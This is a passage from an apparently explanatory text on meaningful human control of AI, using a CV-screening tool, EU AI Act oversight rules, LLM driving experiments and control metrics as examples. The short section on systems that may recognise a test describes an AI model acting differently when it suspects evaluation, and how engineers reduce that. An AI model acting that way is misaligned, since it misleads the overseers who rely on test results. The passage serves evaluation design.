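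The property of compatible representations is meant to prevent this. A representation, or mental model, is what a person or machine uses to predict the system's behaviour and decide what to do. It covers the task, the surroundings, and each party's role, abilities and limits. The representations needn't be identical, but a mismatch can be dangerous, for example when a driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.

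In hiring, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues single out the meaning of competence. "Teamwork" may mean settling disputes in one job and sharing notes in another. The specification could require the hiring manager to define such terms for each vacancy, with examples that applicants can also see. It could also require recruiters to predict which of two CVs the tool will rank higher, and to recognise the kinds of CV it tends to misjudge. The tool, in turn, needs some representation of recruiters' limits, even if only a counter that stops them after 100 applications.

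A richer representation isn't always better. The designers of a car have to decide whether it should register only a pedestrian's position and path, or also her age and likely intentions. The CV tool's designers face a similar choice about age. Knowing applicants' ages could help an auditor find discrimination, but the ranking program might use the same information to discriminate.

A system can also use *inverse reinforcement learning* to estimate what people want, by looking for goals that would explain their behaviour. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people don't plan as rationally as the method assumes. A ranking tool also influences the choices it would learn from. A recruiter in a hurry may choose everyone from the first page, and a tool that inferred her preferences from this would mostly learn to reproduce its own ranking.

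### Mapping who controls what

The recruiter is only one of the people who influence the ranking. Calvert offers a method for finding the others, based on a review of work on weapons, cars and healthcare and on related ideas such as certification. It rests on nine principles. Three of them are tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal control. The others are to:

- consider the system as a whole, including the organisations around it
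- use control as a standard both for designing a system and for evaluating it
- keep improving the system and the people who control it
- involve a broad range of stakeholders
- make clear how people and machines share the work
- build in backups

Calvert notes that backups are an addition to the original theory. The method has five steps, which for the CV tool might go as follows:

1. *Identify the sub-systems.* These include the tool and its recruiters, the company that makes it, the customer's training department, regulators and the wider public.
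2. *Examine proximal control.* The recruiter can move an applicant up the list, and may get better at this with experience.
3. *Examine distal control.* The hiring manager sets criteria, engineers release updates, and regulators can force changes.
4. *Work out the tracing.* The team follows the chain from each person to the ranking, checks what that person knows and can do, and arranges a backup for when someone is absent.
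5. *Work out the tracking.* The team checks whose reasons should affect the ranking and how they can reach it.

Drawing the map may reveal that rejected applicants have no way to influence anything. The specification could let applicants request a review by someone with the authority to change the result. This remedy comes from *contestable AI*, an approach Calvert draws on, in which people can challenge a system's decisions.

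The fifth step is the least developed. Calvert leaves out of the framework the technical question of how AI can respond to human reasons. The map can therefore show that a complaint reaches the engineers, but the team still has to test whether the ranking changes when it should.

The amount of human control can also vary between vacancies. For weapons, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed "if-then" rules that set the human control required according to the mission, place and manner of use. A rule for the CV tool might be that if fewer than 50 people apply, recruiters read every CV before they see the ranking. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, likewise match human authority to risk. They would let AI decide routine matters, require supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to people when risks are high.

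### Systems that change after release

A tool that passes every test at release may change afterwards. If it learns from recruiters' choices, it could gradually pick up their biases, even though its developers designed it to avoid them. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), van de Poel therefore argues that designing for human values at the start is necessary but not enough. Designers also need *meta-values*, which limit how a system may change. The main candidates are reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency.

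Van de Poel wants designers to build these in as hard constraints that the system can't remove as it evolves. For example, the system could store its earlier versions so that people can restore one. The CV specification might require that engineers can restore any version from the past two years within one working day, and that no update reaches recruiters until a named person has repeated the control tests. These requirements would be just as useful for a tool that changes only when its maker updates it.

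Fairness and avoiding harm are not on the list, because what they require depends more on context and may change over time. Van de Poel would handle them in the ordinary requirements, which people can revise.

Restoring an old version doesn't undo what the newer one did. Van de Poel asks only that the system's evolution be reversible, since it would be unrealistic to demand the same of all its consequences. The CV specification therefore also needs to require recruiters to re-examine applications rejected under a faulty version. Accountability is also hard to build into software. The tool can block an update until someone enters a name, but it can't ensure that person understood the test results.

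### Article 14 as a specification

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so the company and its customer will have to follow the Act's rules on human oversight. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The amendment that postponed the rules left the oversight duties unchanged, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real.

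Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, here the software company. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, here the firm that uses the tool. Read as a specification, they leave a good deal to fill in:

| What the Act requires | Who has to act | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Provider | What share of errors they have to catch |
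| Overseers can understand its limits and interpret its output | Provider | How to show that a particular recruiter does |
| Overseers can stay aware of automation bias | Provider | Whether awareness has to change what they do |
| Overseers can disregard, override or reverse a result, and stop the system | Provider | How quickly, and with how much effort |
| Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | How much training, and how many cases a day |

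VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, explains in its guidance that deployers must also make sure the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must suspend use if risks arise.

Article 14 contains one numerical requirement. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can check that two people confirmed it, but two reviewers who approve everything would also meet the requirement. Elsewhere, the Act requires oversight that fits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. This vagueness is understandable in a law that covers both CV-screening tools and medical devices, but it leaves somebody else to choose the thresholds.

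The stated aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim doesn't include making anyone morally responsible. A firm could therefore comply by having recruiters who reduce discrimination, even if nobody understood the tool well enough to answer for its rankings.

European standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers show that they comply. In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed the quality management standard as published and the standards on risk management and human oversight as still in development.

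DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on human oversight in August and took comments until 7 October 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has clauses on several of the gaps, including reaction time, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and what to do when nobody could intervene in time. It distinguishes between reviewing results afterwards, responding to alerts, and monitoring continuously. Most recruiters need the first, while someone supervising a machine may need the last. DIN describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so the CV company probably can't use it to find out how many minutes a recruiter needs.

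The European standards bodies have decided to speed up their AI work. If national members respond well to a draft, the bodies may skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Companies could then get a standard sooner, but with known faults still in it. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Applicants have an interest in this because people they will never meet may be deciding how much oversight is enough.

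### One specification for all four

The company can't wait for the standards, so it chooses its own thresholds. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Test | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Applicants an expert panel would interview who appear in the tool's top 40 | At least 85% | Five past vacancies, which the panel judges without seeing scores | Company's product manager |
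| Usefulness | Recruiters' time per vacancy | At most 14 hours | Timed trial with 400 applications | Customer's head of recruitment |
| Usability | Recruiters who can find the reasons for a rank and correct it within 60 seconds | At least 18 of 20 | Set task at the end of a working day | Company's lead interface designer |
| Acceptance | Recruiters who keep using the tool when they are free to stop | At least 70% after eight weeks | Voluntary trial | Customer's head of recruitment |
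| Acceptance | Applicants who choose the tool over a route without it | At least 60% | Three vacancies that offer both routes and describe them accurately | Customer's personnel director |
| Control | Good applications ranked far too low that recruiters move up | At least 80%, while moving up at most 5% of those ranked correctly | Planted cases during ordinary work | Customer's head of recruitment |
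| Control | Rejections that an inspector can trace to a recruiter, a set of criteria and a version of the tool | All of 50 | Audit of randomly chosen records | Customer's personnel director |

Without the 5% limit, a recruiter could find every planted case by moving everyone up. The planted cases are still needed alongside the usability test, because a recruiter may know how to correct a rank but never notice that one is wrong.

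The head of recruitment can fairly answer for the 80% only if she can hire staff, reduce their workload or stop using the tool. The table leaves out acceptability, so the firm also needs a separate ban on unlawful discrimination, with its own test.

### When the requirements conflict

Suppose a trial shows that recruiters who spend two minutes on each application move up 60% of the planted cases, and those who spend three minutes move up 85%. At two minutes each, the review takes about 13 hours per vacancy, which is within the time limit, but the 60% rate fails the control requirement. Spending three minutes each meets that requirement but takes 20 hours, which saves no time.

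Van de Poel describes four ways to handle such conflicts. A team can convert the values to a common scale and look for the design with the best total. It can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. It can *respecify* a value by expressing it as a different, still adequate set of requirements. Or it can look for a new design that avoids the conflict.

A new design is worth trying first. The assistant that quoted passages from court files made law students about 26% faster. If highlighting passages in CVs saved as much time, recruiters would need about 2.2 minutes per CV instead of three, or just under 15 hours per vacancy. That would still exceed the firm's limit by almost an hour. The firm could then change its usefulness requirement, perhaps because it really needs a shortlist within two working days, which two recruiters could easily produce.

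If neither approach works, the firm needs a rule for deciding which requirement to relax. One rule is to treat control as a minimum that no gain in the other three can offset. Liu and Xu similarly call for "human controllability as a prerequisite". The alternative is to weigh all four requirements together.

The rule for combining the four requirements can change which design is chosen. Suppose, for example, that design A automatically rejects every applicant below a cut-off, while in design B recruiters read every application. On a scale of 0 to 10, A scores 9 for usefulness, usability and acceptance but 2 for control. B scores 7 for each of the first three and 6 for control. With equal weights, A averages 7.25 and B 6.75. A scores higher as long as control makes up less than a third of the total weight. If the specification instead sets a minimum of 5 for control, A fails whatever the weights.

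The case for a minimum control score is that high scores on the other requirements don't make up for a lack of control. Saving time doesn't enable anyone to answer for a rejection. The firm also gets most of the benefit from a faster tool, while applicants bear most of the harm from weak control, so an average hides who is harmed. And a manager who wants A has an incentive to argue for giving control a low weight. Van de Poel raises a related worry that negotiated compromises may satisfy the most powerful stakeholders and still be morally unacceptable.

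Those who favour weighing can reply that control comes in degrees, so it seems arbitrary to reject a design at 79% and accept one at 80%. A strict minimum could also do serious harm. It could rule out a hospital alarm that saved many lives, only because doctors could rarely check it in time, and that would be hard to defend to the patients. Weighing at least forces people to state what they are giving up for control. But it requires a common scale, and Kozlovski's doubts about scoring reasons apply here too.

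For the CV tool, it is probably better to set a minimum level of control first and compare only the designs that meet it. The team still has to weigh control against its drawbacks when choosing the 80% minimum, but it can do so openly, before anyone knows which design will be ruled out. For the hospital alarm, the minimum could require less of the doctor at the bedside and more of the people who test and approve the alarm.

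Sometimes the conflict is between stakeholders rather than between requirements. The team can then look for features that almost everyone wants, which designers call *value flows*, and avoid those that some people strongly oppose, called *value dams*. For example, showing the reasons for a rank may be a value flow, and automatic rejection may be a value dam. Stakeholders can support the same requirement for different reasons. A union may oppose automatic rejection because it is undignified, and the firm's lawyers because it invites lawsuits.

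### Deciding not to deploy

The specification should say that the firm won't use the tool if no design meets the minimum, and name someone who can enforce this, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. Without such a clause, people who have spent a year on the project may be tempted to lower the minimum from 80% to whatever the last trial achieved.

If the firm didn't deploy the tool, the recruiters would go back to reading 400 CVs at three minutes each, and they may overlook good applicants or discriminate without anyone measuring it. The firm should therefore test its existing process against the same requirements. Poor results would be a reason to improve the recruiters' work, but they wouldn't make an uncontrolled tool acceptable.

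The firm can also use the software less. It could use it only to check whether applicants for a driving job hold the right licence, and have a recruiter confirm each negative result. Or it could ask applicants three questions about the job instead of requesting a full CV, which might shorten the reading enough that nobody needs a ranking.

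## How engineers test for control

The simplest test of tracking uses pairs of cases that differ in one respect. *Meaningful human control* compares a tracking system to a thermometer, which doesn't react when only the humidity changes. Engineers therefore need some pairs that differ in something the system should respond to and others that differ in something it should ignore.

### Paired cases

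For the CV tool, engineers could take 200 CVs for a driving job and make two copies of each. One copy lacks the licence that the job requires. The other has a different name but is otherwise identical. The tool should give the first copy a lower score and the second the same score. Engineers have to report both rates, because a tool can do well on either one without tracking anything. These figures are invented:

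| Tool | Lowers the score when the licence is missing | Changes the score when only the name differs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every CV the same score | 0% | 0% |
| Gives random scores | 50% | 100% |
| Responds to licences and names | 95% | 40% |
| Responds to licences | 95% | 2% |

The first tool passes the name test perfectly, and an engineer who ran only that test might call it fair.

Pairs are most informative when they separate features that usually go together, as the photos of huskies in snow do. *Meaningful human control* gives the example of someone who accepts new jobs only because they pay more. If interesting jobs also tend to pay better, this person will seem to care about the work. An offer of a duller job at a higher salary would reveal that they are tracking salary.

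The number of pairs matters too. If none of 100 name changes affects the score, name changes in general could still affect it about 3% of the time. Editing can also produce cases that make no sense, such as a CV with ten years of lorry driving and no licence, and a tool's response to those is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. The test can't determine which features ought to matter, so somebody has to decide that beforehand, along with the direction in which the result should move.

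### Giving a model reasons

AI models that interpret images and text are harder to test in this way, because the same prompt can lead to different decisions and the model may invent its explanation afterwards. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a driving problem in which an automated car has followed a cyclist for 24 seconds. The opposite lane is empty, but double solid lines forbid overtaking. In earlier research, most experts on automated vehicles had recommended overtaking anyway.

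Without further guidance, none of the three versions overtook. The researchers then added 13 reasons drawn from interviews with experts, including safety, legality, efficiency and comfort. With these reasons, the largest version overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step. The smallest overtook only when the prompt told it how to reason.

If a system gives one answer in 20 of 30 runs and another in the remaining 10, two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 44% of the time, so a single pair of runs would show almost nothing. Repeating each case 30 times makes the effect of the added text clear. The researchers always added all 13 reasons together, so it remains unclear which one made the difference. Adding an equally long but irrelevant text instead would complete the paired test.

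In a second stage, the researchers put an oncoming car in the scene and varied five factors one by one and in combination. That made 120 combinations and 3,600 decisions. They then estimated the effect of each factor:

| Case | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting case: oncoming car 1.7 seconds from collision, 12 seconds behind the cyclist, explanation of any length | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision | 74.3% |
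| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded strongly to the gap in traffic, as it should. It was less likely to overtake when its passenger was in a hurry, which surprised the researchers. A test that counted any change in behavior as a success would have counted the response to the hurried passenger too.

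Time spent behind the cyclist made no detectable difference, even though it affects the cyclist's comfort. But the researchers compared only 12, 18 and 24 seconds, all longer than the 10 seconds at which they say cyclists become uncomfortable. A comparison with five seconds might have given a different result.

The limit on explanations had the most worrying effect. In one scene with an oncoming car, GPT-4.1 overtook in 28 of 30 runs when it could explain itself at any length, and in none when it had to be brief. Brevity may have left it less room to work through the problem. But the length of an explanation is no reason to overtake or to stay behind, and a car whose decisions depend on it is tracking something other than the traffic. GPT-4.1 is far behind current models, so these figures are more useful for showing how the test works than for judging AI drivers.

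### Scoring a car's path

Engineers can also score the paths a car might take by how well each one fits the reasons of the people concerned. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, did this for a similar scene with three people in it. A policymaker wants the car to obey the lane markings, a driver wants to save time, and a cyclist wants safety and comfort. With one reason each, the score of a path *T* is

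S(T) = B × [w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T)]

Each *F* is one person's score for the path, the average of ratings between 0 and 1 for every moment. The weights *w* set how much each person counts and add up to 1. The balance term *B* is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero.

The researchers compared four paths. Three overtook the cyclist, with a small, medium or large gap, and the fourth stayed behind. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This result is odd because the cyclist's safety and comfort made up a third of the weight.

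The formulas for the individual scores may explain why. If distances are in metres, the safety part of the cyclist's score is multiplied by about 0.82 for each metre that the car is too close. If the cyclist needs two metres, the safety score would still be 0.67 at the moment a car touched the cyclist. A driver who has waited five seconds too long gets only 0.37. Averaging over the whole path further reduces the effect of a brief danger. So although the weights are equal, the constants in the formulas make a short delay lower the overall score more than a collision does.

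The balance term doesn't help with this. It depends only on the weights, so for any given weights it multiplies all four scores by the same number and can't change which path ranks first. It can only show that the weights are lopsided. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the paper reports a balance of 0.487, but its printed formula gives 0.404. Leaving out the formula's denominator produces the reported figure.

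The method is still useful for exposing priorities. An inspector can work out which weights would make a car's chosen path the best one, and compare them with what the manufacturer says it values. Suryana and colleagues found that small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path came out best, and they leave open how to choose the weights. They also concede that a police officer may see a path as either legal or illegal, while their formula treats legality as a matter of degree.

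To test for tracking, engineers have to change the scene and see whether the car changes its path. A good score in one scene isn't evidence of tracking, since a car that always overtook would get the same score. Engineers also have to test more than the choice of path. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, holds that tracking must extend from perception and prediction to evaluation and control. The software in the Tesla that mistook a truck for sky could have given the car's path an excellent score, because it hadn't detected the truck.

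### A score for tracing

Tracing is about people, so changing the system's inputs won't test it. Simeon Calvert and colleagues at Delft devised an *evaluation cascade* for automated driving, which Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, explain and apply. Assessors score everyone who might control the system, from 0 to 5, on four aspects:

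1. How far operational control is exerted.
2. How far a human is involved.
3. How well that person can understand and use the system.
4. How well that person can understand their moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, the assessors keep the highest score that anyone achieved. The lowest of these scores is the final score. In the worked example, a car that either a human or the automation can drive scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement and 2 for each of the two kinds of understanding, so its final score is 2 out of 5.

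Taking the lowest score is sensible here. An average would give this car 3.25, as if good steering could make up for a driver who doesn't understand the automation. But the lowest score alone leaves out a lot of information. If training raised the driver's understanding of the system from 2 to 4, the result would still be 2, because the score for moral responsibility would still be 2. Assessors should therefore publish all four scores.

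Taking the highest score for each aspect is a more serious problem, because the scores can come from different people. In this invented example, a driver knows that she is responsible but not how the software works, and an engineer is in the opposite position:

| | Operational control | Involvement | Understands system | Understands responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
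| Engineer | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest score | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest so far | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The car gets 4 out of 5, although nobody has both kinds of understanding. The same gap separated the programmers who knew a weapon's limits from the commanders who felt responsible for it. Assessors can fix the calculation by taking the lower of each person's last two scores, then using the highest of those results. The driver and the engineer would each get 1, so the car would score 1.

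The scores are subjective. Two assessors may disagree about whether a driver's understanding deserves a 2 or a 3, and the difference directly affects the result. An assessor who asks the driver to predict what the car will do in ten situations has better grounds for a score than one who reads the training manual.

### The human's share of the result

A person may understand a system well and still have little effect on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much the person contributes. In its simplest form it is

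responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

*Z* is the final action, *Y* is the machine's advice, and *H* is entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. *H(Z | Y)* is therefore the uncertainty about the action that remains once the advice is known. The measure ranges from 0, when the advice determines the action, to 1, when the advice gives no information about it.

Suppose a recruiter either invites or rejects each applicant, the two outcomes are equally common, and she follows the tool's advice 95% of the time for both. The total uncertainty is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

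−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

Her responsibility is therefore about 0.29. If she followed the advice 99% of the time, it would be 0.08.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and an operator who makes the final decision. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has independent information. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's responsibility fell below 20%. When the machine was three times as good, the operator's responsibility was close to zero. The results were the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only stop it, because the information flowed in the same way. However, the model leaves out time, and a real operator with four seconds to object would probably notice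 a difference.

The model provides good support for the conclusion that a human in the loop may contribute very little, but using its responsibility measure as a design target would be a mistake. In the model, responsibility always falls as the machine improves, so a firm could raise its recruiters' score by buying a worse tool. A recruiter who ignored the tool and tossed a coin would score 1, while one who always did the opposite of its advice would score 0, because the advice would still determine the result.

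A competent recruiter who reads every CV carefully and independently reaches the same conclusion as a good tool 95% of the time also scores 0.29, the same as someone who simply clicks "accept" on 19 out of 20. To tell them apart, the firm could have recruiters judge some applications before they see the advice. If a recruiter agrees with the tool on 75% of those applications but on 95% of the ones where she sees the advice first, the advice is probably changing about one decision in five.

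Scores from different jobs aren't directly comparable either. If the tool recommended inviting only 10% of applicants, and the recruiter still followed 95% of each kind of advice, her score would be 0.49. The measure also covers only causal responsibility. A manager who understood the tool and chose to rely on it may be to blame for a rejection she had no part in.

### Telling good output from bad

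Above all, a supervisor needs to object to wrong outputs and not to correct ones. Signal detection theory, which Douer and Meyer also use, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Engineers need two rates, which correspond to those in the break-even formula. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that she flags.

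The theory imagines that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer with 60% hits and 5% false alarms has a sensitivity of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9.

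| Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| 85% | 20% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.5 |

The second and third reviewers are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but the third objects more readily. A training course that moved people from the second row to the third would raise the hit rate by 25 percentage points without making them any better at telling the two apart. The last row shows the performance required by the CV tool's specification. The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel* reached only about 1.1.

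Readiness to object also depends on how common errors are, which leads many tests to overestimate how well reviewers will do at work. Take a perfectly rational reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.9, for whom a missed error is as bad as a false alarm. If one output in five is wrong, she should catch about 59% of the errors. If only one in 100 is wrong, she should catch about 7%, even if she is just as attentive, because almost everything that looks slightly suspicious will turn out to be fine. A firm that tested her on a batch with 20% errors would badly overestimate the share she would catch at work if only 1% of the outputs there were wrong.

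Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Even if her false alarm rate were known to be exactly 5%, her sensitivity could be between 1.3 and 2.5. The calculation treats all errors alike, so a team should report results for the most harmful ones separately.

### Planted faults and timed takeovers

To calculate a hit rate, engineers must know which outputs are wrong. In ordinary work they often don't, so they plant faults, like the misranked applications in the CV tool's specification. They need a simulator to do this for a car, because the fault may cause a crash.

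George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people wearing headsets drive through a virtual landscape at a fixed 50 km/h. They could steer but not brake, and the automation overtook slower traffic for them. In each of eight automated drives, it failed at some point to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards him without warning. The researchers changed the undetected motorcyclist's position between drives so that people couldn't learn where to expect him.

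They compared two ways of sharing the wheel. In *shared control*, the driver and the automation both applied force to it all the time. In *traded control*, the automation let go as soon as the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually took over again when the driver relaxed. The main measures were:

- reaction time, from the start of the faulty manoeuvre to the driver's first detectable response
- the shortest time to collision, meaning how many seconds from a crash the car came
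- the number of takeovers
- the conflict between the driver's force on the wheel and the automation's.

Drivers reacted sooner and kept further from a crash with shared control than with traded control. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.3 standard deviations, but part of it may come from how the researchers defined a reaction. In shared control, drivers counted as reacting once their force began to oppose the automation's, whereas in traded control they had to push hard enough to take over. Differing definitions may also explain part of the difference in takeovers, which were more frequent in shared control. The shortest time to collision is better evidence because it was defined the same way in both modes, but that difference was much smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations.

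Drivers also rated how much control they felt they had. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. Complacency seems an unlikely explanation, because shared control had both the faster reactions and the higher ratings. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when it resisted them less, although it was following a recorded path and couldn't respond to their intentions. So engineers can't use drivers' ratings as a substitute for measuring reaction times.

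The sample was small, and all the drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. The researchers treat their results as preliminary evidence for the method, not as findings about drivers in general. They had also warned the drivers that the automation might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene. Banner had no such warning when he switched on his autopilot on an ordinary road. Each drive in the study lasted under two minutes and included a failure, so nobody had time to grow complacent. Results like these are best read as an upper limit on how well people would do.

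How engineers report reaction times also matters. Suppose ten drivers have three seconds to avoid a crash. Eight react in two seconds and two in six. The average is 2.8 seconds, which is within the limit, but two drivers crash. A better measure is the share of drivers who react correctly within the deadline, counting anyone who never reacts as a failure. Leaving those drivers out because they have no reaction time would improve the average by ignoring the worst results.

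### Systems that may recognise a test

People behave differently when they expect a fault, and an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Engineers therefore can't be sure that a good test result will hold in use. The model may still behave the same way in tests and in use, since it might also suspect a test during much of its ordinary work.

Suppose engineers test an AI agent that screens job applicants on 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and the name never affects its decision. If the CVs are obviously artificial, the test shows how the agent treats names when it can tell it is probably being tested, but a firm wants to know how it treats them when the applicants are real.

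Engineers can reduce this problem by building pairs from real applications and mixing them into ordinary batches, in the same format and at the same pace. They can also compare the agent's decisions in tests with its decisions at work on similar cases. If it rejects 2% of qualified applicants in tests and 9% in use, the cause may be a difference in the applicants rather than in the agent, so someone has to review the cases. The firm also needs a person who can suspend the agent during the review.

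## How social scientists study control during development

Social scientists study questions about control that can't be settled by testing a system, such as whose reasons it should respond to, what its operators believe they are responsible for, and whether the person a firm names to suspend its AI hiring agent would dare to do it. They interview people, watch them work, give them decisions to make and hold workshops.

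### Interviews with drivers

Tesla tells drivers who use its automation to stay alert and ready to take over. To find out what drivers do, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which also handles turns and junctions. Nordhoff had collected the interviews, which averaged 78 minutes, for another purpose. Nobody had told the drivers about meaningful human control, so they couldn't fit their answers to the theory.

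To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for passages about emergency braking, collision warnings, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring. They judged whether each feature had behaved as Tesla describes and whether the driver had felt safe. Both were true in more than 80% of the passages about lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring. Emergency braking and collision warnings had saved some drivers from crashes, but had also reacted to obstacles that weren't there and missed debris on the road.

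Developers can learn most from cases where a feature worked as specified and the driver still objected. One car stayed in its lane but drove so close to parked vehicles that its driver felt unsafe. It would have passed a lane-keeping test, because the specification didn't cover distance to parked vehicles. Engineers can turn complaints like this into new tests.

No passage described a feature failing while the driver still felt safe. This may only reflect the method, since the judgements of failure and safety both relied on the same driver's account. A hazard that both the car and the driver missed would never come up in an interview.

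For tracing, the drivers had answered questions about their hands, alertness, readiness to intervene and responsibility. Thirty-nine said they kept both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they kept only one on it. Many paid less attention with Autopilot on motorways than with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they trusted less. Some put just enough weight on the wheel for its sensor to detect. Nineteen agreed that they had to keep control and take responsibility. Suryana and colleagues report no group that disagreed, but they dropped any theme that fewer than five drivers raised, so up to four drivers could have disagreed without appearing in the results.

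The researchers conclude that neither system is fully under meaningful human control. The interviews support this with regard to attention, but they are weaker evidence about responsibility. The researchers took their criteria from Tesla's instructions, and treated the driver as the accountable person because Tesla does. A driver such as Banner could have agreed with all of Tesla's rules, and accepted that he would lose in court, without having had a fair chance to prevent the crash.

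Other drivers may also be less careful than those interviewed, because Tesla had used safety scores to choose who got the beta and the researchers recruited through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. Suryana and colleagues recommend comparing interviews with data recorded by the car.

In his dissertation, Suryana proposes that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. The Tesla interviews differ slightly, suggesting that drivers can accept responsibility in general and still stop paying attention. Keeping drivers worried might improve their attention, but it would also give them much less reason to buy the car.

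### Experiments with professionals

In an experiment, researchers don't have to rely on people's memories of what they did. Before today's AI agents existed, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to send simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, to a ward or home. Beds were scarce, and patients got worse while they waited. The professionals first worked alone and then with simple software in three arrangements:

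- **Advice:** the software made recommendations and the professional decided.
- **Division of work:** the software passed morally difficult cases to the professional and decided the rest. The professional could change who handled which patient.
- **Autonomy:** the software decided everything, based on a questionnaire about the professional's values.

The professionals thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. They felt responsible and adequately in control when the software advised them. Many changed their minds when it disagreed with them, because they thought its advice represented what doctors generally decide. The advice actually came from ten people without medical expertise, whom the researchers had asked to place the patients as if beds were unlimited. A questionnaire about felt control would not have revealed that the professionals were mistaken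 about whose judgement they were following.

The participants were uncomfortable with the autonomous software and didn't feel responsible when using it. They had influenced its decisions beforehand by stating their values, but this didn't feel like control when they couldn't overrule a decision. Few made much use of the software's explanations under time pressure. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

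Seven people are enough to discover a problem but too few to rule one out. If one professional in ten would misunderstand the software in a dangerous way, a sample of seven has a 48% chance of including no such person. The researchers also presented the three arrangements in the same order each time, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the differences. Technical problems kept one professional from trying the division of work.

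Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 21 people from outside medicine and varied the order. They found no significant difference between arrangements in how much control people felt, but teams followed the ethical guidelines most often when the person and the software divided the patients, and least often when the person worked alone. With only 21 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference in felt control. Still, a developer who had asked only how much control people felt would have had no reason to choose one arrangement over another.

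*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which tested whether human overseers correct an AI that discriminates. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

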